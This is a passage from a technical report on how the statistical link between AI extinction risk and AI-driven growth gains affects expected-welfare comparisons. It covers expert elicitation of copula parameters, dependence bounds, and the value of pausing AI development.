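An analyst of AI doesn't even have calm years to estimate the copula's parameter from, so it makes sense to vary both the parameter and the copula's shape, particularly when the result depends on rare draws.

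### Asking experts about the link

Without data, people have to estimate the parameter. Clemen and Reilly describe two indirect ways to elicit it, besides asking directly for a correlation.

One method is to ask an expert about pairs, such as how likely the lighter of two randomly chosen men is to also be the shorter. Twice that probability, minus 1, is Kendall's tau. An answer of 75% gives a tau of 0.5 and, for a Gaussian copula, r = sin(π × 0.5/2) = 0.71. This works well for height and weight because there are many men to compare. Clemen and Reilly warn that it may work less well for one-time events such as the extinction of a species, since the expert has to imagine a second, independent case. With AI, the expert would likewise have to picture two separate worlds, each with its own AI, p and V, and judge how likely the one with the higher V is to also have the higher p.

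The analyst can also ask a related question that involves only one world: how likely are p and V to fall on the same side of their medians? *Multivariate normal copula*, a guide to the elicitation software SHELF, uses this question for patients dropping out of a clinical trial at two centres. If the expert's answer is q, then r = sin(π(q − 0.5)), so an answer of 80% gives an r of 0.81. In a Gaussian copula, this probability always equals the one from the question about pairs.

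The other indirect way is to fix one quantity and ask the expert for the median of the other. For example, the analyst could ask what the median of p would be if V turned out to be 1.36, its 90th percentile in example B. With a Gaussian copula, the analyst converts both percentiles to standard normal values and divides the value for p by the value for V. An answer of 24.5% is at about the 82nd percentile of p, which corresponds to a normal value of 0.90. The 90th percentile of V corresponds to 1.28, so r is 0.90/1.28, or about 0.70.

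Clemen and Reilly use the expected percentile instead of the median, with a different formula:

expected percentile of p = 0.5 + rank correlation × (percentile of V − 0.5).

With r = 0.7, the expected percentile of p is 77%, and the formula gives a rank correlation of 0.67, close to the true 0.68. Using the median percentile, 82%, would give 0.79, so the analyst has to make clear whether the expert should report the expected percentile or the median.

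An analyst who needs only expected welfare can skip the copula and ask what extinction probability the expert would give after learning V. Suppose the answers are 7% for a V of 1.04, 15% for 1.2 and 23% for 1.36. The risk then rises by 5 percentage points for each 0.1 of V. Multiplying this slope, 0.5, by the variance of V, 0.0133, gives a covariance of 0.0067, and expected welfare is again 1.013. The question must refer to welfare if humanity survives, because an expert who hears that the economy has in fact boomed will infer survival and give too low a probability.

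If the extremes matter, the analyst has to ask experts about them separately. *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that Arbenz and Canestraro tried with actuaries, who found it easy. The expert lists the possible causes of an extreme value of one quantity and judges how likely each cause is to make the other quantity extreme too. Suppose that when V is in its top tenth, the cause is an AI takeover of most decisions with 60% probability and a boom under human control with 40%. If p is in its top tenth in 80% of the takeover cases and 25% of the boom cases, the chance that p is in its top tenth when V is in its own is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 58%. This is between the Gaussian copula's 47% and the survival Clayton copula's 71%.

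### How well people judge dependence

*Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) used two experiments to compare six ways of asking people how two quantities are related. Asking directly for a correlation was the most accurate method and the one people found least difficult, and it didn't lead to mathematically impossible combinations. Experience with the quantities, training in a method, and averaging one person's answers from several methods each improved accuracy somewhat. According to Werner and colleagues' review, the least accurate method was asking for the probability that both quantities are low, or both high.

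The review also reports conflicting results. Some researchers found direct questions about correlation unreliable, even with trained statisticians who could look at a scatterplot. The studies that favour direct questions mostly involved people who had learned some statistics, and used familiar quantities, such as height and weight or the returns on shares. None of these results shows that people can judge the correlation between economic growth and human extinction.

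Experts can make large errors in estimating correlations even when they have data. Morales-Nápoles, Hanea and Worm (2014), in *Experimental results about the assessments of conditional rank correlations by experts*, asked 14 researchers and graduate students to estimate rank correlations for two models of sulphur dioxide emissions and air pollution in Alabama. One model was fitted to real data, which the participants had received a week earlier, and the other had altered correlations. The participants used two estimation methods. The average error was 0.23 for the best combination of model and method, and between 0.43 and 0.49 for the other three. People who were good at forecasting single quantities were not necessarily good at judging dependence, so an expert's record of forecasting growth or AI progress may be a poor guide to how accurately they estimate the correlation.

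How much such errors matter depends on the margin. In example B, an error of 0.49 in the correlation changes expected welfare by about 0.005, a quarter of the margin in favour of developing AI. In example A, the same error changes it by 0.013, nearly two-thirds of the margin. An expert who said 0.5 when the true correlation was 0.99 would lead the analyst to the wrong decision.

### Mistakes in the simulation

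The easiest mistake is to treat the copula's parameter as the correlation between p and V. This matters little in example B, where the parameter is 0.70 and the correlation is 0.68. With the long-tailed V from the table, a parameter of 0.7 still gives a rank correlation of 0.68, but the ordinary correlation is only 0.32. An analyst who multiplied 0.7 by the two standard deviations would get a covariance of 0.035 instead of 0.016. They would then calculate expected welfare as 0.985 instead of 1.004, which would reverse the decision.

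The opposite mistake is to specify a correlation that the marginals do not allow. With that V, even perfect positive dependence gives a correlation of only 0.42, so 0.5 is impossible with any copula. Ko and Papakonstantinou give the integral that converts one kind of correlation into the other for a Gaussian copula. A simple check is to compute the correlation of the drawn p and V and compare it with the intended one.

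A second kind of mistake changes the marginals. One example is mixing the two normal numbers in step 2 of the recipe with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 because they add up to 1. The result has a standard deviation of 0.76 instead of 1, its percentiles bunch in the middle, and its correlation with the first number is 0.92. The error shows up in the quartiles. In example B, a quarter of the risks should be below 7.5% and a quarter above 22.5%, but this mistake moves those points to about 9.1% and 20.9%. The SHELF guide recommends the same check, comparing the sample's quartiles with those the expert gave. Checking the average matters even more, because raising the average p by one percentage point lowers expected welfare by 0.012, nearly twice the effect of the link.

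Too few draws can hide the link's effect. In example B with independent draws, (1 − p)V has a standard deviation of 0.143. The standard error of the average is that figure divided by the square root of the number of draws, or 0.0045 for 1,000 draws. If an analyst ran 1,000 independent draws and then 1,000 new ones with r = 0.7, the linked run would show higher welfare about one time in ten, even though its true value is lower. If the result changes noticeably when the analyst reruns the program, there are too few draws. Reducing the standard error to 0.0005 takes (0.143/0.0005)², or about 80,000, unpaired draws (draws not matched with those of another run). With the long-tailed V, it takes about a million.

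If the averages of p and V are already known, the analyst needs fewer draws. The draws are used only to estimate the covariance, which is then subtracted from the exact figure for independence. In example B, the product of the deviations of p and V from their averages has a standard deviation of about 0.01, so about 400 draws give the same standard error of 0.0005.

Using fresh draws for each policy wastes even more effort when comparing policies. Suppose a safety rule would cut every p in example B by a tenth but lower welfare by a fixed 0.015. Its true net benefit is 0.003 if p and V are independent. With 10,000 fresh draws for each policy, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.0020, and the rule appears harmful about one time in fifteen. If both policies use the same 10,000 draws, the chance differences between the draws cancel and the standard error falls to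 0.0001. Matching that with fresh draws would take about 350 times as many. Reusing draws also works for comparing values of r, provided the analyst keeps the independent normal numbers from step 1 and repeats only the later steps.

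## Bounding the answer when the link is unknown

An analyst who can't defend any particular link can still calculate the lowest and highest expected welfare that any link could produce. If both are on the same side of 1, the decision doesn't depend on the link.

### The two extreme links

The limits come from the Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds, which Wassily Hoeffding and Maurice Fréchet derived in the 1940s and 1950s. They limit the copula C(u, v), the chance that p and V are at or below their percentiles u and v:

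max(u + v − 1, 0) ≤ C(u, v) ≤ min(u, v).

The chance that two events both happen can't exceed the chance of either one, which gives the upper limit. The lower limit is the least they can overlap. Two events that are each 90% likely must both happen at least 80% of the time, but two that are each 10% likely need not overlap at all. The chance that p and V are both in their top tenth can therefore be anywhere from 0% to 10%. At every pair of percentiles, perfect positive dependence gives the upper limit and perfect negative dependence gives the lower limit.

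These are limits on probabilities, but a formula of Hoeffding's turns them into limits on covariance:

Cov(p, V) = ∬ [P(p ≤ x and V ≤ y) − F(x)H(y)] dx dy,

where F and H are the marginal distributions of p and V. If the marginals are fixed, only the joint probability can change, so the covariance is largest when that probability is as high as possible everywhere. Expected welfare falls as the covariance rises, so it is lowest under perfect positive dependence and highest under perfect negative dependence.

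Swapping values between two draws shows the same thing without calculus. Suppose one draw has a higher p than another but a lower V. Exchanging their values of p raises the sum of the products pV by the difference in p times the difference in V. Repeating such swaps until none are left puts both columns in the same order, and each swap raises the average product. Puccetti and Wang (2015), in *Extremal Dependence Concepts*, trace this argument to a 1934 book by Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya.

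### Sorting the draws

The recipe takes three steps:

1. Draw p and V separately, with the same number of draws of each, and sort both columns from lowest to highest.
2. Pair the columns row by row and average (1 − p)V. This is the lowest possible expected welfare.
3. Reverse one column and average again. This is the highest.

For comparison, the figure under independence is the average V multiplied by 1 minus the average p. It should come from the same draws, so that sampling error in the two averages affects all three figures alike.

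Simulation is unnecessary when the marginals have formulas. *Coskewness under dependence uncertainty* (2023) gives the general expressions, in which a single number U, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, sets both quantities. In example B, the same-order pairing has p = 0.3U and V = 1 + 0.4U, and (1 − p)V averages 1.01. Replacing U with 1 − U in the formula for p raises the average to 1.03.

| Case | Lowest | Independent | Highest |
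|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 0.994 | 1.020 | 1.046 |
| Example B | 1.010 | 1.020 | 1.030 |
| Example B with the long-tailed V | 0.999 | 1.020 | 1.041 |
| The four draws from the first section | 1.313 | 1.350 | 1.378 |

The case for developing AI holds under any link in example B, but depends on the link in example A. The four draws were already sorted, with both columns in the same order in pairing A and in opposite orders in pairing B. Their range is uneven, extending 0.037 below the value under independence and 0.028 above it, because p and V are both skewed. The two distances are equal if either distribution is symmetric.

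### When the link is worth studying

The link is worth studying only if the margin under independence is smaller than the largest possible covariance. The margin is 0.020 in both examples. The largest possible covariance is 0.026 in example A and 0.010 in example B, so an analyst in example B can skip the link and work on estimating the average risk.

Only a positive link can reverse the decision if developing AI is better under independence, and only a negative link can if holding back is better.

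The covariance of p and V can never exceed the product of their standard deviations, so that product gives a quick first check. If it is below the margin, sorting is unnecessary. The product can be much larger than the covariance found by sorting when the two distributions have different shapes. With the long-tailed V, the product is 0.050, while sorting gives 0.021. The sorted value is still just above the margin, so only a nearly perfect link could reverse the decision.

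The panel forecasts used earlier don't pass this check. For the panel's economists, expected welfare under independence was 0.995, which favours holding back by a margin of 0.005. Within a scenario, V had a standard deviation of about 0.15. If the standard deviation of p is 8 percentage points, the covariance could be as large as 0.012 in magnitude. That exceeds the margin, so a negative link might reverse the decision.

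*Sharp Lower and Upper Bounds for the Covariance of Bounded Random Variables* (2021) derives limits on the covariance of two quantities when an analyst knows only the range and average of each. The extreme cases are distributions in which each quantity takes only its lowest and highest values. Someone who knew only the ranges and averages in example B would have to allow for a covariance as large as 0.03 and an expected welfare anywhere from 0.99 to 1.05. Knowing that both distributions are uniform reduces the largest possible covariance to a third of that, which settles the decision.

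### What partial knowledge adds

An analyst usually knows something about the link, and even a little knowledge can narrow the range. The table shows how different pieces of knowledge affect the range in example A.

| What the analyst knows | Expected welfare |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the link | 0.994 to 1.046 |
| The covariance is not negative | 0.994 to 1.020 |
| How slow and rapid progress each affect p and V | 0.994 to 1.015 |
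| The correlation is between 0 and 0.5 | 1.007 to 1.020 |
| p and V are both high or both low 80% of the time | 1.004 |
| The covariance is not positive | 1.020 to 1.046 |

If the correlation between growth gains and extinction risk can't be negative, independence gives the upper bound on the value of developing AI. In example A, this assumption removes half the range but leaves the decision open, because the negative correlations it excludes all favour developing AI. Ruling out a positive correlation would settle the decision in favour of development, as would capping the correlation at 0.5. An analyst may find a cap easier to defend than a single estimate.

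The third row uses the scenario probabilities from the section on shared scenarios, where rapid progress made a high p and a high V each 80% likely. Those probabilities rule out every negative link but not a perfect positive one. *Static marginal expected shortfall* (2025), a study of financial losses, similarly tightens the bounds using each risk's correlation with a common factor. The improvement depends on those correlations and is zero when neither risk is correlated with the factor.

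The 80% answer fixes expected welfare exactly in example A only because p and V take two values each. When they take many values, the answer leaves a range, which an analyst can calculate with improved Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds. *Marginal and dependence uncertainty* (Bartl, Kupper and colleagues, 2017) discusses these bounds, which show how far one or more known joint probabilities restrict all the others. Suppose an expert says that in example B there is an 80% chance that p and V fall on the same side of their medians. The rank correlation could still be anything from −0.23 to 0.99, and expected welfare anything from 1.010 to 1.022. With a Gaussian copula, the same answer implies a single rank correlation of about 0.79, so most of that precision comes from the choice of copula.

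### When the marginal distributions are uncertain too

The sorting recipe takes the distributions of p and V as given. Bartl and colleagues consider perfect knowledge of marginal distributions unrealistic even in finance, where they can be estimated from market prices, and it is even less realistic for human extinction.

Suppose the top of p's range in example B could be anywhere from 26% to 34%, rather than exactly 30%. Under independence, expected welfare is then between 0.996 and 1.044. If the link is also unknown, the range widens to between 0.985 and 1.053. The decision is no longer safe, even under independence.

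A probability box, or p-box, represents this kind of uncertainty with two cumulative distribution curves, and the true curve can lie anywhere between them. For example, if an analyst knows only the minimum, median and maximum of a quantity, half the probability must lie between the minimum and the median and half between the median and the maximum, but it can be distributed in any way within each half.

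Iskandar (2026), in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, combines p-boxes with unknown links. The illustration is a herd of imported animals. Inspectors test some of them, and if a test finds disease, they destroy the herd at a cost. If diseased animals get through, there may be a far more expensive outbreak. Four inputs are uncertain:

- the probability that an animal is infected, known only to have a minimum of 0.02%, a median of 0.16% and a maximum of 0.32%
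- the cost of an outbreak, known only to lie between 5 million and 20 million and to average 10 million
- the test's sensitivity (how often it detects a diseased animal), with a fully specified distribution averaging 85%
- the test's specificity (how often it clears a healthy one), with a fully specified distribution averaging 90%

Iskandar divides each input into 20 equally likely slices. A cell combines one slice from each of the four inputs, so there are 20⁴ = 160,000 cells. A computer finds the lowest and highest loss within each cell. Assuming independence or a particular copula determines the probability of each cell. If the link is unknown, the cell probabilities can take any values that add up to 1/20 for each slice.

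Finding the extremes is then a linear program, a standard problem of maximising or minimising a weighted sum subject to fixed totals. Example A is a tiny version with four cells. Each value of p and each value of V must come up half the time, so the only free number is how often the low p goes with the low V. This can be anything from 0% to 50%, and expected welfare falls in a straight line as it rises, so welfare is highest at 0% and lowest at 50%. In the herd model, the computer solves two linear programs for each possible size of loss, one for the smallest probability that the loss stays below that size and one for the largest.

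Iskandar ran eleven scenarios with different assumptions about the links. The table shows six of them, with losses in millions. The first pair of inputs is infection probability and outbreak cost, and the second is sensitivity and specificity.

| Scenario | Link within first pair | Link within second pair | Link between pairs | Median loss | Chance that loss exceeds 3 million | Median in standard simulation |
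|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent | Independent | None | 0.308–2.912 | 0–47.7% | 1.434 |
| 4 | Independent | Gaussian | None | 0.308–2.912 | 0–47.5% | 1.393 |
| 8 | Unknown | Gaussian | None | 0.308–3.024 | 0–50.0% | 1.378 |
| 9 | Unknown | Unknown | None | 0.308–2.968 | 0–50.0% | 1.432 |
| 10 | Independent | Gaussian | Unknown | 0.308–3.080 | 0–52.5% | 1.427 |
| 11 | Gaussian | Gaussian | Gaussian | 0.308–2.912 | 0–47.7% | 1.418 |

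Scenario 10, which leaves the link between the two pairs unknown, gives the widest bounds. Standard simulation requires a single distribution for each input and gives medians between 1.378 and 1.454 million across all eleven scenarios. An analyst who varied only the links in a standard simulation would conclude that the median is known to within about 0.08 million, but the evidence is consistent with a range of nearly 2.8 million.

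Most of that range comes from the marginals. Scenario 4 makes the same assumptions as scenario 10 except that it treats the two pairs as unrelated, and its range for the median is 94% as wide. But leaving the link unknown raises the highest possible chance of a loss above 3 million from 47.5% to 52.5%. Small differences between scenarios are unreliable. Scenario 9 permits every link that scenario 8 does and more, so its range should be at least as wide. It is narrower, so the calculation must contain a numerical error of at least 0.056 million.

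### Three or more linked inputs

With two columns, sorting gives both the highest and the lowest average product. With more columns of positive quantities, putting them all in the same order still gives the highest, but the lowest is harder to find because three continuous quantities can't all be perfectly opposed to one another. If takeover risk always falls when misuse risk rises, and misuse risk always falls when V rises, then takeover risk must rise with V. If all three pairs have the same correlation, that correlation can't be below −0.5.

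An analyst who chooses each link separately may therefore choose links that can't all hold at once. *Towards Puffin* (Gray, De Angelis and Ferson, 2021) gives an example in which x and z have perfect positive dependence, y and z have perfect negative dependence, and x and y are independent. The first two links force x and y to have perfect negative dependence, so x and y can't be independent.

For three quantities uniform between 0 and 1, the average product is 0.125 under independence, and the lowest it can be under any dependence is 0.055, by the formula in *Coskewness under dependence uncertainty*. Putting two of the quantities in the same order and the third in the opposite order, a natural guess for the minimum, gives 0.083. Puccetti and Wang know of no formula for the minimum with general marginals.

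The rearrangement algorithm, which Puccetti and Rüschendorf introduced in 2012, searches numerically for the minimum. It takes one column at a time, multiplies the other columns together row by row, and puts the chosen column in the opposite order to these products, so that its highest value is paired with the lowest product. It repeats this for each column until nothing changes. In the following example, welfare depends on the chance of surviving an AI takeover, the chance of surviving deliberate misuse of AI, and V. Each cell gives the two survival chances, takeover first.

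| Draw | V | Start | After reordering takeover | After reordering misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 100%, 80% | 90%, 80% | 90%, 90% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 90%, 90% | 100%, 90% | 100%, 100% |
| 3 | 1.4 | 80%, 100% | 80%, 100% | 80%, 80% |
| **Expected welfare** | | 0.963 | 0.961 | 0.956 |

No column needs reordering after that, and checking all 36 arrangements confirms that 0.956 is the lowest value. Putting all three columns in the same order gives the highest, 1.004. Treating the columns as independent gives 0.972, so in this example only a link that makes the safest AI also the most productive could justify going ahead.

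The algorithm doesn't always find the minimum. *Algorithms for Finding Copulas Minimizing Convex Functions of Sums* (2015) describes a version for making row totals as equal as possible and notes that it can stop too early. Puccetti and Wang give an example with three columns that each contain the numbers 1 to 9. The best arrangement makes every row add up to 15, but the algorithm can stop at one with totals from 11 to 19 because reordering any single column doesn't improve it. Starting from several random orders and keeping the lowest result reduces this risk. No known fast method always works, and *Improved Algorithms for Computing Worst Value-at-Risk* (2015) notes that a closely related problem is NP-complete, which makes such a method unlikely. Dividing the inputs into cells becomes impractical much sooner, since 20 inputs with only five slices each produce about 95 trillion cells.

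Perfect positive dependence may not be the worst case when the question is about a threshold rather than an average. Gray and colleagues consider five quantities between 0 and 1 and a disaster that occurs if they add up to 4.5 or more. In a simulation with independent uniform draws, the chance of disaster is about 0.025%. Perfect positive dependence raises it to 10%. The highest possible chance is 20%, which occurs when all five quantities fall in their top fifths together and offset one another so that they always add up to exactly 4.5 there.

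### Are the bounds too wide to guide policy?

Bartl and colleagues say the main pitfall of this approach is that the bounds are often "too wide to be informative". In finance, for example, the bounds on an option's price may be no tighter than those implied by ruling out free profits. The extremes also rest on implausible links. Perfect positive dependence would require every increase in AI's benefits, however small, to come with an increase in extinction risk.

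That is a good reason not to treat either end of the range, or its midpoint, as an estimate. But it doesn't weaken a result like example B's, where the decision stays the same even under links too extreme to be credible. In example A, where such links do change the decision, the analyst only has to judge whether the correlation could exceed 0.77, rather than estimate it precisely.

An analyst who rules out extreme links still needs to be careful about rare draws, because a link can look ordinary except when every quantity is near its maximum. De Vecchi, Nendel and Vanduffel (2026) prove in *Hidden Dependence and Aggregate Tail Risk* that even a small departure of this kind from a Gaussian copula can produce the worst case for measures that depend only on the most extreme losses. In their credit example, the worst-case loss can equal the whole portfolio.

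Dependence in the tails affects averages much less than it affects the chance of joint extremes. Suppose p and V in example B are independent, except that whenever one is in its top 1%, the other is too. The chance of both being in the top 1% rises from 0.01% to 1%, but expected welfare falls by only 0.0003. With the long-tailed V, it falls by about 0.006, more than a quarter of the margin, because the top 1% of draws accounts for a fifth of the average growth gain.

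If the range of expected welfare still includes 1 after the analyst has used everything known about the link, the choice depends on a decision rule, and Iskandar describes several. Under interval dominance, one option beats another only if its lowest value is above the other's highest, which leaves example A undecided. Under maximin, the decision-maker picks the option with the best worst case. In example A that is holding back, because developing AI could give an expected welfare as low as 0.994, compared with 1 for holding back. The analyst can instead assign a probability to each possible link, as Zhang and Shields do with many candidate marginals and copulas. They reweight one set of simulation runs instead of running the model again for each candidate. If every correlation from 0 to 1 is equally likely in example A, expected welfare is 1.007 and developing AI is the better choice. Maximin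 favors holding back because it puts all the weight on perfect positive dependence, the least plausible link in the range.

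## What the link does to the case for pausing AI

So far this report has compared developing AI with never developing it. Governments and companies are more likely to consider a pause, which stops or delays frontier development in the hope of lowering the risk. A pause gives up some growth and removes some danger, so its value depends on whether the growth and the danger occur in the same worlds.

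### A partial pause in example A

Suppose a partial pause cuts both the extinction probability p and the growth gain G by a tenth. In example A, where p is 2% or 28% and V is 1.0 or 1.4, the higher p falls to 25.2% and the higher V falls to 1.36.

| p | V | Expected welfare without the pause | With the pause | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0 | 0.980 | 0.982 | +0.0020 |
| 2% | 1.4 | 1.372 | 1.336 | −0.0365 |
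| 28% | 1.0 | 0.720 | 0.748 | +0.0280 |
| 28% | 1.4 | 1.008 | 1.017 | +0.0093 |

The pause does harm only when AI is both safe and productive. That combination never occurs under perfect positive dependence and is most common under perfect negative dependence. The next table splits the average change in welfare into the gain from lowering the risk and the loss from giving up growth.

| Link | Gain from lower risk | Loss of growth | Net value of the pause |
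|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.0180 | 0.0173 | +0.0007 |
| Perfect positive | 0.0206 | 0.0150 | +0.0056 |
| Perfect negative | 0.0154 | 0.0196 | −0.0042 |

A positive link between growth gains and extinction risk strengthens the case for a pause in two ways. A pause saves more welfare because the risk it removes mostly threatens the best futures. It also loses less welfare, since the growth it gives up is the growth people were least likely to live to enjoy. A negative link reverses both effects.

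For any correlation, the pause's net value is 0.0007 + 0.19 × Cov(p, V). The coefficient is 0.19 because the pause leaves 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the covariance and removes the other 19%. The pause therefore becomes harmful once the correlation falls below about −0.14. A complete stop removes all of the covariance, so a positive correlation strengthens the case for stopping more than the case for a partial pause. Under perfect positive dependence, the partial pause raises expected welfare from 0.994 to 0.9996, still slightly below the 1 from never developing AI.

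These results depend on the cuts being proportional. If a pause instead lowered p and V each by a fixed amount in every world, their covariance would not change and the link would not affect the value of pausing. A proportional cut in growth gains is plausible, because a delay postpones large and small gains equally and so loses a similar share of each. A proportional cut in risk is less certain, because the most dangerous systems may also be the hardest to make safer.

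A government that can recognise danger in advance can do better by pausing only when p is 28%. Its expected gain is then 0.0093 if p and V are independent, 0.0046 under perfect positive dependence and 0.0140 under perfect negative dependence. The conditional pause is worthwhile however p and V are linked, because it never gives up growth when AI is safe and productive.

### Waiting to learn about growth

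A pause can also give society time to learn before it makes a choice it can't undo. Suppose people in example A could find out V before deciding whether to develop AI. They would not observe p, but they might learn something about p from V.

Suppose p and V are independent and society waits to learn V. If V is 1.0, society has no reason to take any risk, so it holds back and gets 1. If V is 1.4, it goes ahead and gets an expected 0.85 × 1.4 = 1.19. The average is 1.095, compared with 1.020 for developing AI without waiting. Learning p as well would add nothing, since going ahead is worthwhile at a V of 1.4 even if the risk is 28%.

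Under perfect positive dependence, the best choice without observing V is to hold back, which gives an expected welfare of 1.000. Observing V first raises this only to 1.004, because a V of 1.4 means the risk is 28%, and going ahead then gives an expected welfare of 1.008, barely better than holding back. Under perfect negative dependence, a V of 1.4 means the risk is only 2%, and observing V first raises the best achievable expected welfare from 1.046 to 1.186.

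A positive link can strengthen the case for stopping but weaken the case for waiting to learn about growth. It lowers the value of going ahead, but it also means that evidence of higher growth is evidence of higher extinction risk. The two nearly cancel, so people learn little that would change their decision. If waiting had a fixed cost of 0.01, it would be worthwhile under the other two links but not under perfect positive dependence.

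A weaker link reduces the gain from learning V by less. For correlations below 0.77, the gain is 0.075 minus 0.065 times the correlation. At 0.36, the correlation that shared scenarios produced in example A, the gain is still 0.052.

All these gains require a way to learn about growth without risking extinction. Economists can study how fast businesses adopt today's models, but perhaps they can learn how much a dangerously capable system would add to growth only from such a system. The table shows what happens if people must take part of the risk to observe V and take the rest only if they continue.

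| Link | Best choice without learning | Learning without risk | Learning requires half the risk | Learning requires all the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.020 | 1.095 | 1.058 | 1.020 |
| Perfect positive | 1.000 | 1.004 | 0.999 | 0.994 |
| Perfect negative | 1.046 | 1.186 | 1.116 | 1.046 |

If people have to run the whole risk to learn V, the option to stop afterwards is worthless, because the survivors have already faced all of the risk. Under perfect positive dependence, a trial that carries more than 40% of the risk is worse than never starting.

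### Learning about the danger

Waiting can be much more valuable under a positive link if society learns about the danger in the meantime. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) studied an economy in which each sector chooses between an old technology and a new one that grows faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, and if it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's productivity, so their model assumes a positive link between growth and harm.

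Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming. Each year without one makes people more optimistic, so sectors adopt the technology gradually, starting with those where it could do the least damage. In the version with numbers, where the two technologies start out equally productive, a sector should adopt the new one when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is the extra output from the new technology, N, compared with the old one, O. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it arrives if so, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The brackets contain the loss from being stuck, which is the output of the old technology plus any damage δ beyond what the new technology produces. Each is discounted at ρ and grows at its own rate, g.

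Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% probability, μ, that a disaster is coming, and assume it would take 20 years on average to arrive. They also assume that half the sectors using the technology can't switch back, and that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. μ falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology brings 2.6% growth, and almost 60 years if it brings 3.8%.

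Faster growth slows adoption because it makes the permanent damage grow faster, while a short delay gives up little compared with the technology's whole future. The size of this effect depends heavily on the 4% discount rate. At that rate, a permanent annual loss that starts at 1 has a present value of 71 if it grows 2.6% a year and 500 if it grows 3.8% a year. The damage can also exceed everything the technology produces, whereas extinction in example A can destroy at most V. When Acemoglu and Lensman assume the damage is smaller than output, faster growth speeds up adoption.

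They assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate however few sectors use the technology. The economist Joshua Gans questions this for harms such as job losses, which are hard to assess without real deployment. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in Economic Policy, explains that slowing down makes little sense in such cases if society can undo the deployment later. Extinction can't be undone, so people would have to learn about that danger from weaker systems, or from tests in isolation, instead of from deploying the dangerous ones.

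### How long a pause should last

Houlden's *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (2024) adds pauses to Jones's model of growth and extinction risk. In the model, AI raises growth to 30% a year and carries an annual extinction risk of 1% while it runs. A six-month pause, during which the economy keeps growing at 2%, lowers that annual risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. The effect of the pause on welfare ranges from a loss of about 0.4% to a gain of 3.27%, depending on the discount rate and how quickly the value of extra consumption falls.

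Houlden also let society choose the length of the pause. If each year of pausing lowers the annual risk by about 10%, a 5-year pause reduces it from 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause to 0.27%. In the original results, a pause was worthwhile only if risk fell quickly and either the discount rate was low or extra consumption kept much of its value. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code, which had sometimes selected a choice that was better than similar ones but not the best overall. The corrected code finds that pausing is worthwhile in more cases, so the original conclusion was too pessimistic about pausing.

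Each of Houlden's calculations fixes both the growth rate and the initial risk, so it leaves out any link between them. An analyst who drew the two jointly would have to choose one pause length for all draws or let the length depend on evidence. The partial pause in example A suggests that a positive link would favour a longer pause across all draws if pausing reduces every risk by the same proportion.

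The length also depends on whose welfare counts. Bostrom counts only people already alive and measures the benefit mainly in years of life. In the simplest version, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, so V is 35 and going ahead lengthens the average life if the risk is below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, V is 1.5 and the cutoff is 33%. Suppose those two outcomes are equally likely and carry the risks from example A. Expected welfare is then 15.5 if risk and benefit are independent and 13.3 under perfect positive dependence. Never developing superintelligence gives 1, so it is the worse choice however strongly risk and benefit are linked.

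How long to wait is a separate question. Waiting lets safety research reduce the risk, but people continue to die of other causes. Bostrom finds that the best delay is longest when safety improves at a moderate to slow rate. A short wait is enough if safety improves very fast, and waiting achieves little if it improves very slowly.

Bostrom expects the fastest safety progress just after the dangerous system exists but before anyone deploys it widely, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help with their work. Very rapid progress might last weeks or months, followed by about a year of fast progress and then several years at a more ordinary pace. Under many assumptions, the best plan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", his term for reaching this stage quickly and then pausing for a few months or a few years.

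The length of the pause can also depend on test results. In one version, the initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a new test whenever they reduce the risk by another 20%, and a system with a 30% risk has a 30% chance of failing a test. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. Testing helps only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results and the tests themselves do not expose everyone to the danger.

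### Safety research during a pause

Gan's model of risk ceilings explicitly links growth and danger. An AI company divides its computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research. As capability rises, the same amount of customer computing produces better services, but each model becomes more dangerous to operate. In the numerical scenario, capability growth more than triples the monthly value of services from a fixed amount of customer computing. Without safety research, it also raises the monthly hazard of operating the model from 0.002 to 2.8. Safety research can weaken this positive link, but it takes computing power away from customers.

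Under the policy Gan calls learn-then-replay, the company spends the first year putting all its computing power into safety research and holding capability fixed. It then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, but one year later. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the company needs only 12.5% of it, instead of 50%, for the research that path requires. The rest goes to safety research until development is complete, 30 months after the start.

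| Policy | Chance of catastrophe | Five-year service value lost |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | 0% |
| Learn-then-replay, less productive safety research | 8% | 13% |
| Cheapest version, normally productive safety research | 8% | 4.1% |

In the second row, safety research is 69% as productive as in Gan's central case, which is the lowest productivity at which this policy keeps the monthly hazard under the chosen ceiling. Customers receive nothing for the first 30 months, so they lose all of the service value over the first two years. In the third row, safety research is as productive as in the central case, and the company can learn for 7.5 months and then serve customers with part of its computing power. A regulator who could prove that safety research was this productive could offer the same level of safety with less than a third of the loss to customers.

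These figures are illustrative and rest on judgments from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). The paper gives a 75% chance of AI takeover during 18 months of full-speed development, and about 40% under rules based on risk assessments. The forecasters say they are "highly uncertain" and offer the numbers as examples. The catastrophe they describe is an irreversible loss of human control, which might not mean extinction.

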